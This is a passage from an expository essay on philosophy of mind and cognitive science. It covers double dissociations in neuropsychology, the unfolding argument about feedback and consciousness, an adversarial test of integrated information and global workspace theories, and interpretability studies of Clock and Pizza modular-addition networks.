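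Concrete words have more features that the clean-up units can use, so the network can still process them when the direct pathway is damaged. Abstract words depend less on the clean-up units, so they are less affected when those units fail. Both kinds of word use both parts of the network, but to different degrees, as in the example of the module with two halves.

In 1995 David Plaut examined individual lesions to the network more closely. Damage to the direct pathway mostly impaired abstract words, and damage to the clean-up connections mostly impaired concrete ones. But Malharin and colleagues report that random damage at either place could produce either deficit. Two simulated patients with injuries in the same place could therefore form a double dissociation, depending on which connections each had lost.

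Malharin and colleagues tested a simpler network with no intermediate or clean-up units. They made 100 damaged copies, removing between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections at one of two places. When they damaged the connections from letters to meaning, most copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always hurt concrete words more, so only damage to the letter-to-meaning connections produced a double dissociation. They also counted any difference between the two kinds of word as a dissociation, however small, a much weaker standard than the one J.J. and P.S. meet.

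*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* uses another network to argue that apparent double dissociations are just the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose that injuries to a single mechanism impair tasks X and Y equally on average, and that the difference between a patient's two scores has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Among 1,000 patients, about 23 will score at least 20 points higher on X than on Y, and about 23 will show the reverse. If journals publish mainly these striking cases, readers will see what looks like a double dissociation.

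J.J.'s scores differed by 71 points and P.S.'s by 50 in the other direction, so this explanation works only if the spread is much wider. Both men took the naming test seven times in two weeks, and each showed the same contrast every time. The contrasts were therefore not due to luck on the day, though they could still be due to chance in which connections each injury destroyed.

There are two main objections to treating such networks as counterexamples. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, points out that the direct pathway and the clean-up connections do different jobs, so whether Plaut found a double dissociation "without modularity" depends on what counts as a module. The other objection is that in a small network, a single unit can matter so much that it works like a module. Bullinaria and Nick Chater found that apparent double dissociations became single ones as they enlarged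 their networks, and Bullinaria recommends using tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires. Plaut's intermediate and clean-up layers had ten units each. Even so, Bullinaria accepts that damage throughout a large network can produce a genuine double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones.

Chater concludes that double dissociations are not a reliable general method for discovering modules, but that particular deficits can still be informative. For example, one patient read 90 per cent of real words but could not read even the simplest made-up ones. This single dissociation is a problem for some neural network models of reading, in which damage tends to affect irregular words first.

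### Whether behaviour is enough

The psychologist Max Coltheart holds that cognitive neuropsychology can succeed with behavioural evidence alone, and Caramazza holds a less strict version of this view. McGeer (2007), in *Why neuroscience matters to cognitive neuropsychology*, argues against them. She says their method assumes modularity, and also that everyone's mind has the same basic architecture, that damage can affect one module and spare others, and that the undamaged modules carry on as before without forming new structures.

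Caramazza and Coltheart defended single-patient studies by writing that "a single patient can refute some hypothesis about cognitive architecture" by showing a pattern of performance that the hypothesis excludes. Critics reply that researchers need a theory to decide what the pattern is. For example, some regard deep dyslexia as a single disorder and others as a mixture. Caramazza answers that observations depend on theory in every science, and that people should judge the method by whether it makes progress.

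Coltheart also argues that facts about the brain cannot confirm or refute a theory of mental processing, just as knowing a computer's hardware reveals nothing serious about its software. He adds that researchers must know what the modules are before they can look for them in the brain. McGeer accepts that fully explaining how the brain performs a function requires an account of that function, but denies that researchers have to discover the function first. Coltheart's analogy also seems too strong, because an engineer who watched the adding box's registers would learn a good deal about its procedure.

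Caramazza is more moderate. He welcomes research on the brain but doubts that it is essential, because he thinks a difference between two mental deficits must eventually affect behaviour. McGeer replies that different procedures can perform the same task, and that theorists can often fit the same behaviour by changing either the proposed architecture or the proposed damage.

Her main example is Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder that seriously impairs spatial and numerical abilities. People with the syndrome score in the normal range on many standard tests of face recognition, while autistic people often do poorly. These results seem to show that the mind has a face module, which is intact in Williams syndrome and impaired in autism. But recordings of brain activity showed that both groups had less right-hemisphere specialisation for faces than usual.

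More sensitive behavioural tests then showed that people with Williams syndrome rely more on individual features, such as the nose or eyes, and less on how the features are arranged. Turning a face upside down, which disrupts the arrangement, affects them less than it affects most people. McGeer suggests that they become good at recognising faces by a different method, partly because they pay faces so much attention.

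The example shows that a person can score normally while using an abnormal process. It may not show that behavioural evidence is inadequate in principle, since behavioural tests identified the different method. Caramazza could say that the brain recordings only suggested where to look. McGeer acknowledges that the recordings could not settle the matter alone either, because different brain activity might carry out the same mental process.

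The case against the three assumptions is also stronger for developmental disorders than for injuries in adulthood. A child with Williams syndrome may never have developed the usual architecture, whereas J.J. and P.S. presumably had it before their injuries. McGeer suspects that adult patients' test scores may be just as misleading, but her evidence about faces doesn't establish this. But adults often recover some abilities after brain damage. If they do so by learning new methods, their later scores will partly reflect those methods and not just what the injury left intact.

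## The unfolding argument about consciousness and feedback

A patient who recovers an ability by learning a new method may behave as before, although the brain now works differently. Some theories of consciousness hold that this kind of difference can determine whether a system experiences anything at all, even if its behaviour never changes. In 2019, four researchers argued that no experiment could support such a theory.

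### Theories that depend on wiring

In *The Unfolding Argument* (2019), Doerig, Schurger and colleagues criticised what they called causal structure theories, according to which a system is conscious if its parts interact in the right way. The two main examples give a special role to *feedback*, or recurrence, in which a signal from one part of a network eventually affects that same part. In a *feedforward* network, signals travel in one direction only.

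When someone looks at a picture, signals first travel forward from the brain's early visual areas to later ones. According to Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, this forward sweep is unconscious, and consciousness begins when the later areas send signals back. In one experiment, activity in an early visual area rose after about 100 milliseconds when people saw a figure against a background. It did not rise when a second image masked the figure or when the subject was under anaesthesia.

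Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory* begins with features of experience that he treats as axioms. One is that experience is an undivided whole. People don't have one experience of the left half of a room and a separate one of the right half. Tononi infers that whatever produces experience must also be a whole. A number called phi measures how far a system meets this condition. Roughly, a theorist imagines cutting the connections from one part of the system to another and works out how much less the system's present state would then determine about its past and future. Phi is the reduction from the cut that makes the least difference.

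Suppose units A and B each copy the other's last state. Cutting either connection makes a difference, so phi is above zero. If B copies A but sends nothing back, "cutting" the missing connection from B to A changes nothing, so phi is zero. The same is true of any feedforward network, however capable, so the theory implies that none is conscious. Supporters point to studies in which a practical stand-in for phi was low in coma patients, intermediate in minimally conscious patients and highest in awake people.

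### Four premises and a dilemma

Doerig and colleagues argue from four premises:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, and in research on consciousness these depend on people's reports of their experiences.
2. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward system with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment based on physical measurements can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function, except by measuring their internal workings.
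4. Researchers can't assume from the start that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the brain basis of consciousness is what they want to discover.

Suppose a recurrent network answers every question as an awake person would, and a feedforward network gives the same answers. If theorists who think consciousness requires feedback accept that the feedforward network is conscious, their theory is false. If they insist that it is unconscious, their only reason is the theory itself, which makes the theory unscientific.

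Doerig and colleagues also imagine a surgeon replacing the part of someone's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. The implant exchanges the same signals with the rest of the brain as the original tissue did, so the patient still says that the rain is music to the ears, and every experiment on hearing gives the same result as before.

The argument also works in the other direction. An engineer can insert a device with a very high phi into a feedforward network, then add a feedforward stage that reverses the device's effect on the signal. The output is unchanged, just as Anderson's translations between pictures and propositions cancelled out. With a suitable device, the network could report seeing a cat while, according to integrated information theory, it was experiencing the smell of ham.

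### Unfolding a parity unit

The second premise rests on theorems showing that recurrent and feedforward networks can each approximate any input-output function as closely as required, so one can replace the other.

A single recurrent unit can work as a parity machine if it stores its last display and shows 1 when exactly one of the stored value and the new input is 1. The feedforward circuit has two relays. Relay 1 holds the previous input and passes it at the next step to relay 2, which holds it for one step before it is lost. The circuit shows 1 if either one or all three of the current input and the two relay values are 1. All stored values start at 0.

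| Step | Input | Recurrent unit: stored value | Recurrent unit: display | Relay 1 | Relay 2 | Feedforward circuit: display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The displays agree for three steps, whatever the inputs. At the fourth step the feedforward circuit has lost the first input, so it goes wrong if that input was a 1. To match the recurrent unit for T steps, it needs T − 1 relays. At ten inputs per second, that is 35,999 relays for an hour, and no finite number is enough for ever. (A lone unit has no parts for phi to measure the integration of, so this example concerns feedback only, but unfolding also works for larger networks.)

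A general method of unfolding copies the whole network for every step. If a step in the brain took a millisecond, unfolding one second of activity would require a thousand times as many neurons. Doerig and colleagues accept that feedforward networks often need many more neurons than recurrent ones, although they can be more efficient for image recognition. They suggest that brains are recurrent because they have to fit inside a skull. If so, phi could be a useful indicator of consciousness in humans without being identical to consciousness.

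They add that both feedforward and recurrent networks have played Atari video games at superhuman level. This is weaker evidence that the two can behave identically than it sounds, because two programs can reach similar scores with different moves.

No actual machine could work by using Block's table of conversations, because the table would be too large. Size is a weaker defence for integrated information theory, because the theory has implications for every possible system, including an enormous feedforward one. But nobody can run an experiment on a system that size, so the conflict with observation remains hypothetical.

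### A tollbooth with two circuits

In *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, Hanson and Walker (2020) avoided the problem of size by using a machine simple enough to build on a table. It is an electronic tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters, so it needs eight internal states, which fit into three bits. They designed two three-bit circuits for it, one with feedback between the bits and one without, and both work for any number of coins.

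The difference comes from the labels that the circuit uses for its states. The labels below are a simple illustration:

| Coins so far | Labels that need no feedback between bits | Labels that need feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 001 | 001 |
| 2 | 010 | 011 |
| 3 | 011 | 010 |
| 4 | 100 | 110 |
| 5 | 101 | 111 |
| 6 | 110 | 101 |
| 7 | 111 | 100 |

The first set of labels is ordinary binary counting. The right-hand bit flips with every coin, the middle bit flips if the right-hand bit was 1, and the left-hand bit flips if both the others were 1. No bit depends on any bit to its left, so influence runs only from right to left. With the second set, every bit depends on the other two. The right-hand bit, for example, becomes 1 if the other two match and 0 if they differ. In Hanson and Walker's version, randomly chosen labels gave a circuit with phi above zero in every state,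 and carefully chosen labels gave one with a phi of zero.

An observer must infer the same thing about both circuits from the barrier's movements, but integrated information theory treats the circuits differently. The example does not require anyone to believe that a tollbooth is conscious.

Hanson and Walker distinguish between describing a machine by its states and transitions, as Moore did, and describing it by the bits that encode those states. Phi depends on the bits. If researchers infer consciousness from the states and transitions, the two tollbooths falsify the theory. If they infer it from the bits, prediction and inference rest on the same facts and can't conflict. Hanson and Walker accuse the theory's supporters of doing both. In the laboratory, supporters rely on sleep and self-report, but they appeal to internal structure when they defend the possibility of unconscious machines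 that behave like people. To avoid this, a theory's predictions must not vary with details that make no difference to the inference.

### From feedback to any internal feature

*Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel, 2021) extended the problem to almost every current theory of consciousness. Researchers test a theory by comparing the experience it predicts from internal data, such as a brain scan, with the experience they infer from a report or other behaviour. A mismatch counts against the theory.

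A *substitution* replaces one system with another that gives the same report but for which the theory predicts an incompatible experience. Since the reports are the same, researchers infer the same experience in both cases. At least one of the theory's two predictions must therefore conflict with the inferred experience.

Kleiner and Hoel prove that if internal data can vary freely while reports stay fixed, and a theory doesn't always predict the same thing, then for every possible report, a system that gives it can be replaced by another that gives the same report but for which the theory predicts a different experience. They conclude that either the theory is already false or every inference from reports is wrong. A second theorem shows that if a theory's predictions depend only on what the system reports, then either the theory is already false or no conceivable result could refute it.

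| System | Behaviour | Prediction if consciousness is feedback | Prediction if consciousness is reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Reports seeing a cat | Conscious | Conscious |
| Feedforward | Reports seeing a cat | Not conscious | Conscious |
| Recurrent | No response | Conscious | Not conscious |
| Feedforward | No response | Not conscious | Not conscious |

If researchers infer consciousness from reports, the second and third rows contradict the feedback theory, while the reporting theory has no potential falsifiers (Popper's term for possible observations that would contradict a theory).

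Physicists avoid this difficulty with temperature because they can measure the motion of molecules and also use a thermometer. There is no equivalent instrument for experience, and internal data and reports both come from the same physical system. Kleiner and Hoel hoped for a theory with *lenient dependency*, in which internal data and reports constrain each other without either determining the other. They knew of no existing theory that had it.

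The choice between a false theory and worthless reports seems too stark, because a defender of the theory could hold that reports are a good guide to experience in people and a poor one in machines built to imitate them. Kleiner and Hoel reply that trusting only human reports would rule out research on animals such as octopuses, and that brain stimulation might change a person's internal data without changing their reports. The point about brain stimulation is more serious. As for animals, a researcher could reasonably trust an octopus more than a network designed to reproduce its behaviour.

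A similar argument applies to *global workspace theory*, on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to other processes. Broadcasting is a fact about internal organisation, and a lookup table could give the same answers as a system that broadcasts without doing so itself. Doerig and colleagues had thought that their argument spared *functionalist* theories, which identify consciousness with what a system does. They used global workspace theory as their example and sketched a feedforward network that also broadcasts.

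*No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) defends a broad class of functionalist theories with a proof that they allow no substitutions. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2025) answers this kind of defence by arguing that a theory is unfalsifiable if its predictions must always change along with the inferences. Hoel also uses the fact that every computable function has a shortest program. If a theory treats that program differently from a longer one with the same outputs, swapping them produces a mismatch between predictions and inferences. If it treats all such programs alike, only the outputs matter.

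### Replies to the argument

Supporters of integrated information theory deny that only input and output matter. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) summarises a published defence in which supporters accuse the critics of assuming behaviourism and functionalism. They accept that the twin networks are alike in everything the critics mention, "except for consciousness". They start from conscious experience, and think it fair to favour a human over an unknown machine because of what we know about the human's internal structure.

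Each person seems to have evidence of being conscious that doesn't depend on anyone's report, but it is difficult to get from that evidence to phi. Kleiner and Hoel object that the axioms don't lead to a unique mathematical theory, so researchers still need experiments to choose between versions, and in those experiments they can learn about other people's experiences only through measurements.

The fourth premise is easier to attack because researchers already use other signs in place of reports. Once they have established that a reflex eye movement accompanies a reported change in what someone sees, they can use the eye movement alone. They could validate a measure of brain activity in the same way, and the internal difference between the twins would then count as evidence. This would answer the claim that internal measurements are never admissible. But feedback and reports would normally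 occur together in the people used to validate the measure, so the results would not show which to trust in a machine that had only one of them.

The word "function" is also ambiguous. *When philosophical nuance matters* points out that both theories allow consciousness in non-biological systems with the right abstract network structure, which makes them look compatible with functionalism if functions can include internal organisation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes the algorithm a system follows from its physical cause-and-effect structure, and notes that recurrent processing theory could be about either. An unfolded network has the same overall input-output function as the original, but it may not preserve everything a functionalist cares about.

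Another reply is that the two systems respond differently when an experimenter interferes with them. Flipping the parity unit's stored value makes every later display wrong, whereas flipping a relay in the feedforward circuit causes an error that disappears after at most two steps. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) describes a similar pair, a two-variable recurrent system and its unfolded version, and concludes that unfolding establishes equivalent input-output behaviour but not equivalent mechanisms.

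Doerig and colleagues count stimulation by electrodes or magnetic pulses as another input, which the twin must also handle correctly. An engineer could add a wire to the feedforward circuit so that a "flip" counts as an additional 1, and the displays would match again within the three steps. But the experimenter would then be sending a signal to a specially built input, and could still tell the circuits apart by interfering with a relay.

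Such interventions may be necessary even for someone who can record activity inside the system. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* describes two simulated circuits, each with two brain areas, A and B. Only one circuit allows feedback from A to B. The researchers matched the circuits on each neuron's average activity over time and on the range of patterns in single trials, which made them almost impossible to distinguish by recording. Silencing A should reveal the difference, since it can't affect B in the feedforward circuit. Interventions can therefore identify which of two behaviourally equivalent circuits is in the box, which Moore's experimenter could not do, but they don't establish which of the two, if either, is conscious.

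Brains also change as they work. In 2026 O'Reilly-Shah and two colleagues, including Aaron Schurger, one of the original critics, proved that a static feedforward network can't reproduce everything done by a recurrent network whose connections change rapidly with experience. They concluded only that the unfolding argument gives no reason against investigating whether consciousness requires feedback or changing connections, and did not claim that it does.

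Hoel points out that the proofs leave open whether the protection comes from the feedback or from the changing connections, and whether it extends to other substitutes. A table like Block's could still match a changing network for a fixed number of steps, but it would have to include the effects of everything the network might learn during those steps.

Hoel bases a theory of human consciousness on continual learning, and argues that present-day language models are not conscious because their connections stay fixed once they are in use. A single-layer feedforward network could in principle replace such a model, and a lookup table could replace that network. Hoel argues that no informative theory could count the table as conscious, and that an informative theory that counted the model as conscious would fail when the table replaced it. This assumes that an informative theory of consciousness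 exists and that uninformative ones are false. Without these assumptions, the argument shows at most that nobody could test the claim that the model is conscious, and the claim could still be true.

### A test on human brains

Most of these arguments concern machines that nobody has built. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska et al., 2025) reports tests of both theories on 256 people. In this *adversarial collaboration*, supporters of both theories and neutral researchers agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as failure. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data, using a third of the sample to refine their methods and the rest for the final tests.

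Participants looked for a few specified targets among clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers measured brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging in 120 people, magnetic sensors outside the head in 102, and electrodes inside the skull in 34 patients. They concentrated on the brain regions about which the theories differ most. Integrated information theory locates consciousness mainly towards the back of the cortex, while workspace theory emphasises the prefrontal cortex at the front.

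| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does activity show what the person sees? | Best at the back, with nothing gained by adding prefrontal activity | In the prefrontal cortex | Category was detectable in both areas, but orientation was mostly undetectable in the prefrontal cortex |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the image, at the back | A brief prefrontal burst when the image appears and another when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasted as long as the image, but there was generally no prefrontal burst at the end |
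| Which areas synchronise? | Areas within the back of the cortex, throughout the experience | Prefrontal and visual category areas | No sustained synchrony at the back, but some between frontal and early visual areas |

A classifier using recordings from electrodes inside the skull could distinguish faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy from activity at the back of the cortex, for about as long as the image stayed on the screen. It was about 70 per cent accurate when it used prefrontal activity, and for only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds.

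The missing synchrony was the main failure for integrated information theory, which holds that connections within the network specify the experience. For workspace theory, the main failure was the missing burst of prefrontal activity when the image disappeared. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) argue in *Beyond Cortical Signatures* that insensitive equipment can't explain the missing burst, since the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when images appeared and other areas responded when they disappeared.

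Tononi and Stanislas Dehaene, a leading workspace theorist, both signed the paper, which concludes that the results challenge central claims of both theories. The consortium did not declare a winner, and supporters of workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data. Hoel reports that the comparison also led to accusations of pseudoscience.

Ferrante and colleagues had warned that theorists could give up a claim about brain areas while keeping their theory's mathematical core. Nobody measured phi in these experiments, so a supporter of integrated information theory could blame the assumption that high phi should produce sustained synchrony. Popper would ask whether the replacement assumption ruled out anything new.

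The unfolding argument implies that the results of this test can't establish that feedback is what makes a system conscious, since an equivalent feedforward system would give the same reports. The test is still useful because the theories also made claims about ordinary human brains, and it could show that those claims are false.

The experiment did less to separate the two theories from their other rivals. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige note that recurrent processing theory makes the same prediction about the back of the cortex, and that some *higher-order theories*, which tie consciousness to representations of one's own mental states, make the same prediction about the prefrontal cortex. According to PsyPost's *consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*, one count in 2024 found more than 200 theories of consciousness, so the failure of one theory in the experiment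 would have been weak support for the other.

In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) set out a further comparison in monkeys and mice. Tononi is again among them, as is the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache. The animals can't describe what they see, so the researchers will have to infer it from other evidence.

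## Small neural networks that compute the same function in different ways

The recurrent and feedforward pairs in the unfolding argument were mostly hypothetical, but machine-learning researchers have trained real networks that give identical answers by apparently different methods. They can inspect every weight and activation in these networks, whereas psychologists have no such complete access to a brain.

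The connections in a neural network have adjustable strengths called *weights*, which are random at the start of training. A program gives the network examples, compares its answers with the right ones and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. It usually repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody chooses the method the network ends up with, so researchers have to discover it afterwards.

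If the inputs are words or whole numbers, the network first turns each one into a list of numbers called its *embedding*, which training also adjusts. It finally computes a score called a *logit* for every possible answer, and its output is the answer with the highest logit. Someone who sees all the logits therefore knows more about the network's behaviour than someone who sees only the answer.

### Two ways to add around a clock

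*Modular addition* means dividing a sum by a fixed number and keeping the remainder. On a 12-hour clock, for example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 divided by 12 leaves 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to do modular addition on the numbers from 0 to 58, with 59 in place of 12. They trained the networks on 80 per cent of the 3,481 possible pairs and tested them on the rest.

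Their two main examples were small *transformers*, the type of network behind chatbots. A transformer normally has an *attention* mechanism, which uses the inputs to calculate how much each one should influence the next step. Model B had normal attention, but in Model A the researchers fixed it so that both inputs always counted equally. Both models learned to answer every test question correctly.

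In both models, the embeddings placed the numbers around circles, like the hours on a clock face. The number a is at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number. Consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle if k is 1, and other values of k arrange them in a different order.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had already studied networks like Model B and concluded that they add the two angles. Zhong's team called this method the *Clock*. It relies on two identities from trigonometry:

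cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The network has to multiply numbers from one embedding by numbers from the other, which attention makes possible. It then gives each candidate answer c the logit

cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Model A cannot use attention to multiply. Zhong and colleagues concluded that it uses another method, the *Pizza*, which starts from the midpoint between the two points. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 and the midpoint between 12 and 4 both lie in the direction of 2, while the midpoint between 10 and 6 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. The network therefore only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, or in practice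 which pair of opposite slices it falls in.

The midpoint lies at half the angle the network needs, so the network has to double the angle. It can do this without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The two are equal at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, and at 30 degrees they are 0.37 and 0.5. Absolute values are easy for these networks, whose units output any positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. One such unit for x and another for −x add up to |x|. The resulting logit is approximately

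|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock's logit multiplied by the distance of the midpoint from the centre. That distance depends on the difference between the inputs but not on c, so it does not change which answer has the highest logit. The table uses k = 1, and the runner-up is the number next to the right answer.

| Inputs | Right answer | Extra factor | Clock: right answer | Clock: runner-up | Pizza: right answer | Pizza: runner-up |
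|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | 21 | 0.999 | 1.0000 | 0.9943 | 0.9986 | 0.9929 |
| 0 and 29 | 29 | 0.027 | 1.0000 | 0.9943 | 0.0266 | 0.0265 |

Both methods get both sums right, but for 0 and 29 the Pizza's winning margin is nearly 40 times smaller than the Clock's, so a little noise could produce a wrong answer. The problem is worse on a 12-hour face, where the midpoint between 1 and 7 and the midpoint between 2 and 8 are both the centre, although the two sums are different.

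Model A gets around this by adding the logits from several circles. Its three main circles have k = 17, 3 and 44. For 0 and 29, the extra factors on these circles are about 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39, so the two numbers are nearly opposite only on the circle with k = 3.

### Telling the two methods apart

No list of final answers can distinguish the models. Zhong and colleagues used three other measures.

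Calculating *distance irrelevance* requires only the logits. The researcher records the logit of the right answer for every pair of inputs, a and b, groups the pairs by the difference between a and b, and divides the average spread within a group by the overall spread. A value near 0 means that the difference between the inputs accounts for most of the variation, as expected if the network uses the Pizza algorithm.

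*Gradient symmetricity* requires access to the embeddings. The researcher calculates how a logit would respond to a small change in each input's embedding and compares the two responses. If a network adds two numbers, raising either by 1 has the same effect. If it multiplies 2 by 5, raising the 2 by 1 adds 5 to the result, while raising the 5 by 1 adds 2. The Pizza adds the embeddings first, so its two responses should match, while the Clock's usually should not.

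The third measure was how much of the variation in the logits each formula explained after everything except one circle was removed from Model A's embeddings.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 100% | Final answers |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 | All the logits for right answers |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% | Access to the embeddings |
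| Variation explained by the Pizza formula | About 99% | – | Ability to change the embeddings |
| Variation explained by the Clock formula | About 75% | – | Ability to change the embeddings |

Distance irrelevance is calculated from a network's logits, so it is a behavioural measure, much like Sternberg's response times, only if the network outputs its logits. Otherwise, measuring it requires looking inside the network.

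A Clock cannot have symmetrical gradients, so Model A's gradient symmetry score of 99.37 per cent is strong evidence that it is not a Clock. The cut-off for distance irrelevance is less firm. Zhong's team described values below 0.4 as typical of the Pizza, but used 0.6 as the boundary when sorting many networks.

Removing circles is an *intervention*, a change to a system's internal states or connections to see how its output changes. With only one circle left, Model A got 32.8 per cent of sums right and failed completely when the inputs differed by certain amounts. Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference. Both results fit the proposed methods, but under the Clock formula Model B's logit for the right answer should have been the same for every pair, and it varied with the sum. Zhong and colleagues suggested that the last step is imperfect when only one circle remains. This may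 well be true, but they proposed it after seeing the result, so by Popper's rule it needs some further consequence that could turn out false.

The 99 per cent fit is less impressive than it looks, because the wrong formula also explained about 75 per cent. In a test on artificial data in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), each formula explained 81 per cent of the variation produced by the other. This is because the extra factor averages 2/π, or about 0.64, over all pairs, and its square averages a half, so the share explained is 0.64² divided by 0.5, or about 0.81. A more useful test is how much the Pizza formula adds to the share explained by a fit that already includes the Clock formula. It added 0.19 for artificial Pizza data, but never more than 0.0012 for the paper's trained networks, about the same as for random noise.

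A network may also combine the Clock and the Pizza, or use neither. When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention, networks switched fairly sharply from one method to the other, but some seemed to use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. After several attempts, they also trained a wide network with normal attention that counted as a Pizza on both measures. All of their one-layer transformers learned the task, but only 34 per cent had circular embeddings. In the rest, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left the methods of these networks for later study. These results illustrate Duhem's warning that eliminating one of two known candidates does not establish the other.

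### Two mechanisms or one

Two 2025 papers by overlapping teams argue that Clock and Pizza networks are more alike than they had seemed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats the two methods as versions of a single scheme based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder restricts it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must be 10, the only one on both lists.

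The theorem does not help directly with 59, because 59 is prime. But the units in these networks do something similar. Each responds to a group of numbers close together on one of the circles, and the numbers are in a different order on each circle. If k = 1, the neighbours of 10 are 9 and 11. If k = 17, a step of 7 moves one place round the circle, so the neighbours of 10 are 3 and 17, and only 10 belongs to both groups.

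McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, a standard procedure that visits all the neighbours of a starting point in a graph, then all of their neighbours, and so on. A program can keep track of the points in a linked list or a queue and still follow the same algorithm. They say a Clock and a Pizza can likewise carry out the same abstract scheme with different mechanisms.

The scheme makes at least one risky prediction, that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus (59 in Zhong's experiments). This held for Clocks, Pizzas and simpler networks over a wide range of moduli. It could easily have failed, since single-layer networks without learned embeddings use every possible circle, and the number of possible circles is about half the modulus. Other parts of the theory rule out much less. The central claim is that units respond to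 "approximate cosets", the groups of neighbours described above. According to the proof, any unit whose response follows a sine wave satisfies the definition, so this claim adds little to the discovery that the units follow sine waves.

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further and argue that the Clock, as Zhong's team described it, does not occur in practice. They downloaded the original Clock and Pizza models and examined the signals that reach the units just after attention. In a true Clock, each pair of inputs should correspond to a point on the rim of a circle, but in both models the points filled a disc, as the Pizza's midpoints do.

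Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained 703 networks of each of four kinds and found the pair of inputs to which each unit responded most strongly. The two inputs were usually equal or close together, with or without normal attention. Only one kind of network was clearly different. It received the two embeddings side by side instead of blended, and it recorded the two angles separately. Its points formed a *torus*, the surface of a doughnut. Since flattening a torus in the right way gives the disc, they conclude that all four kinds of network use the same family of shapes.

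The reanalysis of the original Clock model is their best evidence. They also retested Zhong's measures and found that neither always separates networks with normal attention from those with fixed attention. This is weaker evidence because the measures were meant to identify methods, not types of attention, and Zhong's team had already found a network with normal attention that used the Pizza method.

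How similar the two kinds of network are also depends on what is compared. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, they differed by only 0.02 to 0.04 in the inputs their units preferred, but by nearly 0.78 in gradient symmetricity, which the paper's table labels a very strong difference. A few units in the networks with normal attention also contained a Clock-like term. On this evidence, Model B is probably not a pure Clock, though it does differ from Model A.

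The two papers raise the question of when two descriptions are rivals. Clock and Pizza are rivals because they give incompatible accounts of the same internal state. After attention, the point for a pair of inputs lies on the rim in Clock and at the midpoint in Pizza. The remainder scheme doesn't specify where the point lies, so it can be true of both. Likewise, the four-state counter is a parity machine, unless "parity machine" means a device with exactly two states.

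Psychologists often sort such descriptions into three levels, which David Marr published in 1982. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply these levels to neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The computational level covers what a system computes and why its general strategy works, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps, and the implementation level covers the physical machinery. McCracken and colleagues think earlier researchers disagreed partly because they compared networks at different levels. But McCracken and colleagues' own scheme is hard to place, since they call it an algorithm in the main text and assign it to the computational level in an appendix.

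Ayonrinde and Jaburi also set two standards for explanations, much like weak and strong equivalence. A *behaviourally faithful* explanation matches the network's outputs, and an *explanatorily faithful* one also matches its internal activity at each layer. The Clock and the Pizza both meet the first standard for Model A's final answers, but only the Pizza comes close to meeting the second. The remainder scheme cannot be judged by the second standard until someone specifies its steps.

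Deciding whether a match is close enough is also difficult. The usual formal test is *causal abstraction*, which checks whether the states of a simple algorithm and those of a network change in step when a researcher intervenes on both. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the test gives only a yes or no result, which makes it awkward for partial or imperfect explanations. A network that is mostly a Pizza with a few Clock-like units would need a more graded test.

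### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

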